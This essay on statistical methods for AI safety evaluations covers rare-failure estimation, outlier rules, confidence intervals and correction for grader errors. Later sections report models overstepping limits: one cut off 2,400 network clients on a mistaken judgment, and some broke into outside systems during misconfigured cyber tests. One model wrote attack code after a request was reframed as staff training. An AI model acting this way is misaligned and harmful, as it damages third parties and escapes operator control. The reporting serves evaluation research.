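Some later work estimates the chance of any harmful answer, which is what evaluators want to know, rather than the chance of one fixed harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues do this by importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, draw answers from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failures.

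These estimates also show how much a small sample of prompts can miss. The researchers had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested, and the probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. The team then used 30% of the reworded prompts to forecast the worst of the other 70%, with good results. That is easier than forecasting for new users, because versions of the same request could fall on both sides of the split. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops another way to estimate the probability of individual rare events, and suggests using the results as inputs to the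 forecasts from the top ten scores.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. The method finds a level of severity that, say, 10% of random prompts exceed, then searches near those prompts for a higher level that 10% of that group exceed. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000, without waiting for it to turn up by chance. The team used as few as 200 evaluations, and their tests included two much newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the behaviour they measured in those two was excessively long answers, which waste money and are not otherwise dangerous. Their prompts were also strings of words generated from another model's vocabulary, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but give little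 indication of how often real users would see the behaviour.

Unusually low success probabilities matter too when an attacker can try the same request many times. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. For one prompt with success probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. The average of this chance over many prompts can shrink much more slowly. If every prompt has *p* = 0.5, ten attempts all fail about 0.1% of the time. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/11, or about 9%, because a few prompts have such a low *p* that ten attempts usually all fail.

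In data from attacks on several leading models, the researchers found enough of these resistant prompts to explain the slow power-law growth observed in earlier studies. A small Llama 3 model was an exception, as attacks succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. The heavy tail here is at success rates near zero, and it determines how long a model can withstand repeated attacks. It is not evidence for or against a Gumbel tail among the most dangerous prompts, but it does mean that a single average success rate poorly predicts what happens after a thousand attempts.

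Developers can avoid extrapolating by testing on a very large sample of realistic conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the misbehaviour. Across several GPT-5 releases, the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate, for a behaviour that was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 replies and occurred at 35.2 per 100,000. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how the model's tools behaved.

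This approach uses the right mixture of prompts, which a line fitted to ten scores from an artificial test may not. But it still depends on observing the failures. The OpenAI team estimated that they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, which is about 30 occurrences a day at a million replies a day.

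## What the rule does to pass/fail results and failure counts

In the test with seven failures in 60 runs, Peirce's rule deletes all seven. With eight failures, it would delete none, and the reported failure rate would be 13.3%. Both results come from treating 0s and 1s as measurements on a continuous scale.

### Failures in sixty runs

Suppose *k* of *N* runs fail, and the evaluator scores each failure 1 and each pass 0. The mean is then *k*/*N*, and every failure lies

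√[(*N* − *k*)(*N* − 1) / (*Nk*)]

standard deviations above it. For a single failure this simplifies to (*N* − 1)/√*N*. In a test of four runs, that is 1.5 standard deviations. Ross's table puts the limit for one doubtful observation at 1.383, so the rule deletes the failure. In a longer test a lone failure lies even farther out. At 60 runs it is 7.62 standard deviations from the mean, while the limit has risen only to 2.663. The rule therefore deletes a lone failure at every size in the table from four runs upwards.

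| Failures in 60 runs | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Decision (limit 2.663) | Observed rate | Rate after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.62 | Deletes all | 1.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 5.34 | Deletes all | 3.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 3.71 | Deletes all | 6.7% | 0% |
| 6 | 2.97 | Deletes all | 10.0% | 0% |
| 7 | 2.73 | Deletes all | 11.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 2.53 | Keeps all | 13.3% | 13.3% |

All the deletions happen in the first round, because the passes lie too close to the mean (0.36 standard deviations when there are seven failures) for later rounds to change anything.

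Chance alone often makes the difference between seven failures and eight. If a model's true failure rate is 12%, a test of 60 runs has a 57% chance of producing seven failures or fewer. If two evaluators each test this model 60 times and apply the rule, there is about an even chance that one will report no failures and the other a failure rate of at least 13.3%.

Eight failures survive because they mask one another. According to NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, masking can occur when an analyst tests for too few outliers. An analyst who began by supposing eight doubtful observations would use a limit of 1.808 and delete all eight. Supposing only two would raise the limit to 2.401, but the analyst would still delete all eight. In Weisstein's description, the analyst repeats the calculation if the rule rejects a different number of observations than the analyst proposed. That check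 doesn't settle whether to delete the failures here, because proposing one rejection leads to none, which ends the procedure, and proposing eight leads to exactly eight.

The rule deletes either all of the failures or none of them. NAG's routine explicitly flags every copy of a value once it flags one.

The outcome also depends on how the evaluator groups the runs. Suppose the 60 runs came in two batches of 30, with four failures in each. Within each batch, the failures lie 2.51 standard deviations from the mean, above the limit of 2.385, so the rule deletes them. The evaluator would therefore report no failures after analysing the batches separately, but eight after pooling them.

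The rule's approximation for the remaining spread hides a more basic problem. Once the analyst deletes the seven failures, the other 53 results are all 0, so their actual standard deviation is zero. A Gaussian curve of zero width fits identical values infinitely well, so an exact version of Peirce's comparison would favour rejection however many failures there were. It would equally favour deleting the 53 passes, because the seven failures are also identical.

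### How high a failure rate can disappear

In a large test with failure rate *p*, a failure lies about √[(1 − *p*)/*p*] standard deviations from the mean. The rule deletes the failures when this distance exceeds the limit *x*. Squaring and rearranging gives the condition

*p* < 1/(1 + *x*²).

For 60 runs, *x* is 2.663 and the cutoff is 12.4%, which is between seven and eight failures. Ross's table stops at 60 observations, but the threshold equation gives an *x* of about 3.55 for 1,000 runs.

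| Runs | Limit for one doubtful observation | Most failures the rule deletes | Fewest it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.878 | 2 (20.0%) | 3 (30.0%) |
| 20 | 2.209 | 3 (15.0%) | 4 (20.0%) |
| 30 | 2.385 | 4 (13.3%) | 5 (16.7%) |
| 60 | 2.663 | 7 (11.7%) | 8 (13.3%) |
| 1,000 | 3.55 | 73 (7.3%) | 74 (7.4%) |

Collecting more data normally makes a low failure rate easier to detect. Under Peirce's rule, more data helps very slowly because the limit rises so little. With a million runs, the limit is about 5.08, and the rule would still delete up to about 37,000 failures.

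Real safety data can fall far below these cutoffs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the report Anthropic issued with Claude 2. The model gave answers judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Those four lie 9.0 standard deviations from the mean, and Peirce's limit for 328 observations is about 3.2, so the rule would have changed the failure rate from 1.2% to zero.

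The rule can also make a model look worse. If 53 of the 60 runs fail and seven pass, the rule deletes the passes as outliers, which raises the reported failure rate to 100%. With 60 runs, it removes whichever outcome is rarer unless there are between 8 and 52 failures.

### Failures counted by test suite

Applying the rule to totals instead of individual 0s and 1s can also delete failures. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 test suites of 50 runs each and counts the failures in each suite. Sixteen suites have none, three have one and one has two. The mean is 0.25 failures per suite and the standard deviation is 0.55, so the suite with two failures is 3.18 standard deviations above the mean. The limit for 20 observations is 2.209, so the rule deletes that suite. In the second round the limit is 1.914, and the rule keeps the suites with one failure, which are 1.36 standard deviations above the mean.

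The evaluator has now lost two of the five failures. The mean falls from 0.25 to 0.16 per suite, a drop of 37%.

Yet the suite with two failures is not surprising. If failures follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.25, a given suite has two or more about 2.6% of the time, and at least one suite in 20 does so about 42% of the time. A simpler calculation, as in the birthday problem, gives the same figure. If five failures land at random among 20 equal suites, the chance that at least two share a suite is also 42%. Under the Gaussian law, by contrast, only about one reading in 680 lies this far from the mean.

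This example is typical, since the rule would delete at least one suite in about 63% of sets of 20 suites that all follow this Poisson distribution. It would often delete suites with a single failure, because even three suites with one failure each are beyond the limit when the other 17 have none.

### Severity scores

Evaluators sometimes grade how bad each answer was instead of recording pass or fail. Suppose a reviewer scores 40 transcripts from 1 (harmless) to 10 (extremely dangerous) and gives thirty 1s, eight 2s, one 3 and one 9. The mean is 1.45 and the standard deviation is 1.32. The 9 lies 5.72 standard deviations from the mean, which exceeds the rule's limit of 2.504, so the rule deletes it. The 3 stays because it lies 1.17 standard deviations from the mean, below the second-round limit of 2.230.

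Deleting the 9 lowers the average only from 1.45 to 1.26, but it lowers the highest reported score from 9 to 3, and a reader would conclude that the model had never done anything worse than mildly objectionable. An analyst who restarted the procedure on the remaining 39 scores would delete the 3 as well, because without the 9 the standard deviation shrinks to 0.50.

Severity scores have several possible values, so the rule is less badly suited to them than to 0s and 1s. They still cluster at the bottom of the scale, and the steps between them may not be equal. The step from 8 to 9 might represent far more harm than the step from 1 to 2, but a standard deviation treats both steps as the same size.

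### Intervals made for counts

Statisticians have long had methods for analyzing failure counts without discarding any failures. One is the exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It gives the range of failure rates compatible with the result. The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which the observed number of failures or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which that number or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For seven failures in 60 runs, the interval runs from 4.8% to 22.6%.

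If no run fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from setting the chance of no failures, (1 − *p*)^*N*, equal to 5% and solving for *p*. No failures in 60 runs therefore means that the rate is probably below about 5%. This is a little lower than the 6% at the top of the two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in the widely used AdvBench test, Kaur gives an exact one-sided bound of 0.57%.

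Medicine uses the same approach for complications that haven't occurred yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces it to the 1990s, when researchers urged doctors to report upper bounds on such risks because an unseen complication may still happen.

Peirce's rule makes these bounds misleading. After it deletes seven failures, 53 passes remain, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5.7%, less than half the observed failure rate of 11.7%. The bound would be correct if 53 runs had happened to contain no failures, but here the analyst removed the failures.

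If a model's true failure rate is 10%, a 60-run test has a 75% chance of producing seven or fewer failures. In all those cases, the exact 95% interval calculated after deletion ends below 7%, so it misses the true rate. The interval would therefore contain the true rate at most a quarter of the time.

Deleting a failure can even reverse which harm rate the evidence favours. Kaur compares two possible rates, 0.1% and 0.05%. One harmful answer in 520 makes the higher rate 1.54 times as well supported as the lower one, while no harmful answers makes it 0.77 times as well supported. So if an analyst deletes the only failure, the evidence switches from favouring the higher rate to favouring the lower one. Neither result is strong evidence, and one failure doesn't always favour the higher rate. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, a single failure in 520 favours the lower rate, because more than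 one failure would be expected at either rate.

### Gaussian error bars on small tests

Like Peirce's rule, the error bars that many evaluators add to their results rely on a Gaussian assumption. They are based on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately Gaussian. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these error bars on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions.

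Those figures average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Gaussian interval does worse when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 2% and 60 runs, it contains the true rate only about 70% of the time, because it has zero width whenever a test has no failures.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and consider the exact interval somewhat too wide. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, also starts from a Gaussian approximation, but it calculates the spread from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate. The table compares three of these methods.

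| Result | Gaussian 95% interval | Wilson | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 60 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 6.0% |
| 1 in 60 | −1.6% to 4.9% | 0.3% to 8.9% | 0.04% to 8.9% |
| 7 in 60 | 3.5% to 19.8% | 5.8% to 22.2% | 4.8% to 22.6% |
| 0 in 53, after deleting seven | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.8% | 0% to 6.7% |

An evaluator who applied Peirce's rule and then added Gaussian error bars would report a failure rate of zero, with no uncertainty, for a model that had failed seven times.

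The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues use starts from the assumption that all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After *k* failures in *N* runs, the estimated mean rate is (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is 1.6% for no failures in 60. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) makes the same assumption for repeated evaluations. It works well for ordinary benchmarks, but it's strange for behaviour that earlier tests have shown to be one in a million, and an evaluator who has that evidence should use it instead.

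Newer simulations support the Wilson interval. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared methods for tests with fewer than 100 items and recommends Wilson for a single pass/fail rate. For tests this small, Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals, which analysts compute by resampling the data. If the data contain no failures, neither does any resample, so the simplest bootstrap interval has zero width, as the Gaussian interval does.

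Arawjo also covers a way to correct for an unreliable AI grader without deleting individual failures. People label a random sample of the answers, and the analyst uses the average difference between their labels and the grader's to adjust the overall failure rate. Suppose a grader marks 10% of 1,000 answers as failures. In a random sample of 200, it marks 11% and people mark 8%. In the simplest form of the method, the analyst subtracts the difference of three percentage points and estimates a rate of 7%. The correction can also raise the rate to account for failures the grader missed. For very rare failures, the random sample has to be large, because a small one may contain none.

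### When failure rates differ

Binomial intervals are too narrow when some prompts are much more dangerous than others and the evaluator runs each prompt several times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while allowing for differences between the tasks gives 7.3 points. More runs of the same 20 tasks would do little to reduce the larger error, because the evaluator would still have tried only 20 tasks.

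Kaur describes a rough adjustment called the design effect. If the evaluator runs each prompt *m* times and the results for one prompt have a correlation of ρ, the *N* runs are equivalent to about *N*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent runs. With ten runs on each of six prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the 60 runs are equivalent to about 32 independent ones, so the interval of 4.8% to 22.6% would be too narrow. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval alongside one that models the correlation directly.

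The Claude 2 result shows why the unit of counting matters. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of the 328 prompts, but the reported figure of four is a number of prompts. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful answers is closer to what users would experience, but nobody can calculate it from the published numbers.

The beta-binomial model handles these differences more fully. It gives each suite or prompt its own failure rate and assumes the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Given a suite's rate, its number of failures is binomial. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) develops models of this kind for evaluations with few runs, and *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies one to benchmarks in which some tasks have very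 few questions.

The average failure rate across the 20 suites is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. Suppose the evaluator believes, before seeing a suite's results, that its rate comes from a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 99.5, which also has a mean of 0.5%. After *k* failures in that suite's 50 runs, the estimated rate is (0.5 + *k*)/150.

| Failures in the suite | Raw rate | Beta-binomial estimate | Estimate under Peirce's rule |
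|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.33% | 0% |
| 1 | 2% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.7% | None (the rule deletes the suite) |

The model shares information between suites, which statisticians call partial pooling. It moves an extreme result towards the average, which keeps the evaluator from making too much of two failures. It also raises the estimates for suites with no failures, and the average over all 20 suites stays at 0.5%. Peirce's rule lowers that average to 0.32%.

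How far the estimates move depends on how much the true rates vary, and five failures provide very little evidence about that. The evaluator's starting assumptions therefore largely determine the result, and an evaluator should try several.

Researchers already use such models. The UK AI Security Institute built a software package for them, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend in *HiBayES*, particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, compared models with and without partial pooling across five tasks and used a pooled one because it predicted the data better. In February 2026, NIST reported testing a related family of statistical models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. When specified well, these statistical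 models gave correct estimates with less uncertainty than simple averages.

### Could a different distribution repair the rule?

A defender of Peirce's rule can accept all this and reply that the problem is the Gaussian curve. An analyst could make Peirce's comparison after transforming the counts, or use a distribution designed for counts.

A transformation can't help with pass/fail results, because it replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers that are the same number of standard deviations apart. Among the suite counts, the suite with two failures is 3.18 standard deviations from the mean. Taking square roots reduces this to 2.59, and taking the logarithm of one plus the count reduces it to 2.80, but both are still beyond the limit of 2.209. Even on a logarithmic scale, the severity score of 9 is 4.38 standard deviations from the mean.

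*Why you cannot transform your way out of trouble for small counts* (Warton, 2018) shows that this is a general problem. As counts get smaller, their variance becomes proportional to their mean under almost any reasonable transformation. Warton's rule of thumb is that transformation can't be expected to even out the variance if many of the expected counts are below one, and in the example all 20 expected counts are 0.25.

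Replacing the Gaussian with the correct distribution for pass/fail results, the Bernoulli, has a more interesting effect. Suppose the analyst keeps all seven failures in 60 runs. The estimated failure rate is 7/60, and the probability of the data is

(7/60)⁷ · (53/60)⁵³.

Now suppose the analyst calls the seven failures abnormal. The remaining runs are all passes, so their estimated failure rate is zero and their probability is 1. Peirce's rule multiplies this by the probability of exactly those seven abnormal observations, which is

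(7/60)⁷ · (53/60)⁵³.

The two explanations tie for any number of failures in any number of runs. A model that fails with probability 7/60 and a perfectly safe model whose results are abnormal with probability 7/60 are equally likely to produce the observed data. If the analyst proposes rejecting only some of the failures, the explanation that keeps them all is more probable. Peirce's principle requires the rejected version to be strictly more probable, so the repaired rule would be harmless but useless, because it would never delete a failure.

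Counts per suite contain more information than pass/fail results, because a suite can have an unusually high number of failures. If the analyst keeps the suite with two failures, the chance of a count at least that high is 0.0265. Rejecting it lowers the estimated mean of the other 19 suites from 0.25 to 0.158, which makes their counts 1.45 times as probable. Multiplying 1.45 by 0.0189, the penalty for calling one suite in 20 abnormal, gives 0.0274. That is slightly more than 0.0265, so a Poisson version of Peirce's rule would still delete the suite. Using the correct distribution removes most of the exaggeration, but the rule still tends to reject sound data.

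A stricter Poisson test would keep the suite, since chance produces a result like it 42% of the time. Such tests date back to at least 1987, when Paul and Barnwal published *Detection of outliers in Poisson samples*. Modern tests that assume Gaussian data are no substitute. The one NIST describes requires the analyst to set an upper limit on the number of outliers. With a limit of ten, it would flag every failure in a 60-run evaluation with ten or fewer failures, including the eight that Peirce's rule keeps. NIST warns that on data far from Gaussian, the test may be detecting the shape of the distribution rather than outliers.

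People have also chosen Peirce's rule mistakenly believing that it avoids this problem. In *Pierce's criterion* (2012), an exchange on a mailing list for the statistical language R, someone with clearly non-Gaussian data between 0 and 1 asked for the rule because the other tests assumed normality. Someone replied that an outlier under one distribution may be entirely expected under another.

A good Poisson test works best when suites have many failures each. If most suites have about 25 and one has 60, the test can show that chance is a very poor explanation. But the test assumes that all suites share one failure rate, and a more dangerous suite violates that assumption even if the data contain no errors. With a common rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one of the 20 suites has three or more failures is about 4%. If the rates vary as in the beta-binomial example, that chance rises to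 about 23%. A test that ignores the variation would flag some suites only because their prompts were harder.

*How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993), a guide for quality-control engineers, distinguishes flagging outliers from discarding them. A rule for discarding data has to be formal and conservative, but a much looser rule is enough for choosing which results to investigate. An evaluator could use a count-based test to decide which suites to examine first.

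## Whether extreme results in safety evaluations are errors or real behaviour

An evaluator can use a statistical test to choose which results to read first, but someone still has to read them. Researchers who read such results in 2026 found both errors and real behaviour. When failures are rare, most of the runs a grader flags may be false alarms. But some of the most extreme results were real model behaviour, including some from tests that were badly set up.

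### An audit against Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow what it calls a constitution, a long document about how they should behave. In a 2026 audit, researchers split this document into 205 testable statements and checked seven models against them. For each statement, an AI auditor invented a scenario and pressured the model for up to 30 turns. An AI grader scored each transcript on 38 scales, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, and high scores on the most serious scales triggered a flag. Other AI models then compared the flagged transcripts with the constitution and confirmed or rejected each suspected violation.

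The last column of the table counts every transcript without a confirmed violation as a pass.

| Model | Transcripts | Flagged | Confirmed | Share of flags confirmed | False flags per 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 238 | 20 | 7 | 35% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 | 25 | 9 | 36% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 45 | 15 | 33% | 16 |
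| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 73 | 33 | 45% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | 74 | 30 | 41% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 207 | 53 | 31 | 58% | 13 |

Overall, the reviewers confirmed 129 of 310 flags, or 42%. False flags distorted the results most for the best-behaved model, Sonnet 4.6. Counting flags alone would have put its violation rate at 9.8%, about five times the confirmed rate of 2.0%. For GPT-5.2, it would have given 25.6%, about 1.7 times the confirmed rate of 15.0%.

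These counts are rough. Another table in the same write-up lists only 153 flags, and the reviewers confirmed 99 of them, or 65%. The reviewers were AI models too, and the researchers spot-checked their work. A confirmed violation also may not be a failure by the developer's own standards. OpenAI never trained GPT-5.2 to follow Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers tested the model against OpenAI's rules, its violation rate was 3.6% at a medium reasoning setting.

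Some of the confirmed violations were extreme, and the transcripts leave little doubt about what the model did. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 was monitoring a computer network at night and mistook a routine backup for an attack. After three minutes without a reply from staff, it cut off 2,400 clients.

The researchers also compared their findings with system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. According to the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reviewed 1,000 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and every flagged case was the grader's mistake. The card also reports that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. In the audit, though, it wrote about 600 lines of code for attacking industrial control systems after the auditor described the request as staff training. Zero failures in 150 requests is compatible with a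 failure rate of up to 2% on similar requests, and the test provides very little evidence about requests that an attacker builds up over a long conversation.

### Why rare failures invite false flags

Suppose a model fails 10 times in a million runs, and a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 passes. The grader will flag about 9 of the 10 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,990 passes. Of these roughly 1,009 flags, about 9 are real failures, or fewer than one in a hundred.

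The same grader would look excellent in a test where failures were common. If 8% of runs failed, it would flag about 72,000 real failures and 920 passes, so nearly 99% of its flags would be correct. Ignoring how common failures are when judging a flag is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for AI monitors that try to predict misbehaviour, accounts for the base rate by reporting what share of flags would be correct if 8% of cases were bad. That 8% is the share of user queries that are malicious, which the researchers acknowledge is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. If misbehaviour is much rarer, a far smaller share of flags will be correct.

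Detectors that have been tested show the same pattern. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers programs that try to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One of them ranked a randomly chosen attacked run above a randomly chosen normal one 87.9% of the time. But when 2% of runs were attacks and the detector was set to catch about 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, only one alert in 250 would be true. But one of the simplest detectors, based on word frequencies, kept more than half of its alerts correct when 2% of runs were attacks.

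The number of false flags also depends on the kind of harmless runs in the test. Several of the detectors flagged harmless runs that resembled attacks more often than they flagged ordinary ones. A safety evaluation full of borderline requests will therefore produce more false flags than everyday use, even with the same grader.

Peirce's rule treats real failures and false flags alike, so applying it would delete all 1,009 flagged results and give a failure rate of zero. Here, zero is closer to the true rate than the flagged rate of 0.1% is, but the rule would also give zero if all 1,009 flags were real failures.

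### Correcting the rate for grader errors

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and explained how to adjust it. Their correction uses the test's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). For an AI grader, these are the share of real failures it flags and the share of real passes it doesn't flag.

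*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. Flags come from real failures that the grader catches and from passes that it wrongly flags, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate).

Solving for the failure rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

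In the million-run example, the flagged rate is 0.001009, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity is 0.999. The numerator is 0.000009 and the denominator is 0.899, so the estimate is 10 failures per million, which is correct. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight error in the specificity would make the estimate badly wrong.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated failures per million |
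|---|---|
| 0.9989 | −101 |
| 0.9990 | 10 |
| 0.9991 | 121 |

Mistakenly assuming 0.9991 instead of 0.9990 makes the estimate about twelve times as high. Mistakenly assuming 0.9989 makes it negative, and analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for AI graders and provide a confidence interval for it. People first label some answers by hand, which gives estimates of the sensitivity and specificity. If *f* is the flagged rate, *p* the failure rate, *N* the number of runs, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the numbers of hand-labelled passes and failures, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

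[*f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + (1 − *p*)² · spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + *p*² · sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁] / (sens + spec − 1)².

When failures are rare, *p*² is close to zero, so the last term hardly matters, but the middle term, which reflects uncertainty about the specificity, keeps almost its full weight. People would have to label about 12 million passes to reduce the standard error from this term to 10 per million, which is still as large as the failure rate itself. Even if the evaluator knew the specificity exactly, the first term would remain, because the number of false flags in a million runs typically varies by about 32 through chance alone, more than three times the number of real failures.

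Reading the flagged runs takes far less work. If reviewers read all 1,009 and judge them correctly, they find the 9 real failures, and the exact 95% interval for the rate of failures that the grader can catch is about 4 to 17 per million. Reviewing only flagged runs biases the count downwards, as it would have in Broadwater and Broadwater's data, but here it leaves out only the one failure that the grader missed. Removing the false flags matters much more than finding that failure, because they outnumber the real failures by about a hundred to one.

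It is still hard to find out how many failures the grader misses because failures are rare, which also makes the evaluation itself hard. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used AI scanners to look for flaws in tests of AI agents. A random sample would have contained very few real violations, so the study selected about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts from each benchmark for people to check. Reaching the target of 100 verified violations was still difficult, and the estimates of the scanners' sensitivity had wide confidence intervals.

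### When correction works and when it misleads

The correction is much more useful when failures are at least as common as false flags, but even then it needs a large enough sample of hand-labelled answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers checked it on 94 pairs that people had judged dissimilar, and it was wrong about three, a specificity of 96.8%. The true false-flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, and the researchers rightly included this uncertainty in their final intervals. With the same 94 labels, an evaluator usually couldn't distinguish a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs from one that never occurs.

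Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when the grader is weak or makes more mistakes on one model than on another. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which measures how well the grader tells failures from passes. This measure is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random, and as it approaches 0 the correction magnifies every error. Fiedler credits it to both C. S. Peirce (1884) and Youden (1950). Peirce used it to score an army meteorologist's tornado forecasts, another case in which the important events were rare and false alarms outnumbered correct warnings.

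In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, one AI grader scored 0.38 on this measure when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. An evaluator who measured the grader's error rates on one model and reused them for the other could confidently conclude that the worse model was better. In some simulations, the correction made the comparison less accurate than the raw scores. Lee and colleagues' method avoids this problem only if the grader's error rates depend solely on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it.

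The constitution audit suggests that this condition often fails in safety tests. If the confirmed violations are right, the grader wrongly flagged 8 of every 100 passes by Sonnet 4.6 and 26 of every 100 by Sonnet 4, perhaps because the older model's acceptable answers were more often borderline. An evaluator who applied Sonnet 4's false-flag rate to Sonnet 4.6 would estimate a negative violation rate.

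Newer methods use the hand-labelled answers more efficiently. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the labelled answers. This prevents the extreme estimates that the simple correction can give when labels are scarce. Their best version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller. That improvement is worthwhile for ordinary failure rates but far too small to correct a twelvefold mistake.

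*Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests only whether the failure rate is below a limit set in advance, rather than estimating the rate, and makes the test stricter to allow for uncertainty about the grader. A developer could use this method to show that a model fails less than 5% of the time, but someone who needs to know whether the rate is 10 or 100 per million would still need very large numbers of labelled passes, or people to read the flags.

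### Four incidents in misconfigured tests

Cybersecurity tests in which models broke into outside systems are the strongest evidence that an extreme result can be real. In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four such incidents, which involved seven runs and four models. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

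Finding these runs took several attempts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search left out a group of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and that group contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

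The wider search suggests that such incidents are uncommon, but it can't rule out more. It found all four known incidents, but a method that misses up to about half of such incidents could plausibly do the same, even if nobody had used those four to design the search. Seven runs in 481 million also isn't a meaningful failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack an outside system. A useful rate would divide the seven runs by the number of tests with an accidental internet connection.

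In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had seemed to believe that the outside systems were part of a simulation. By September, after further investigation, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. It pointed to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

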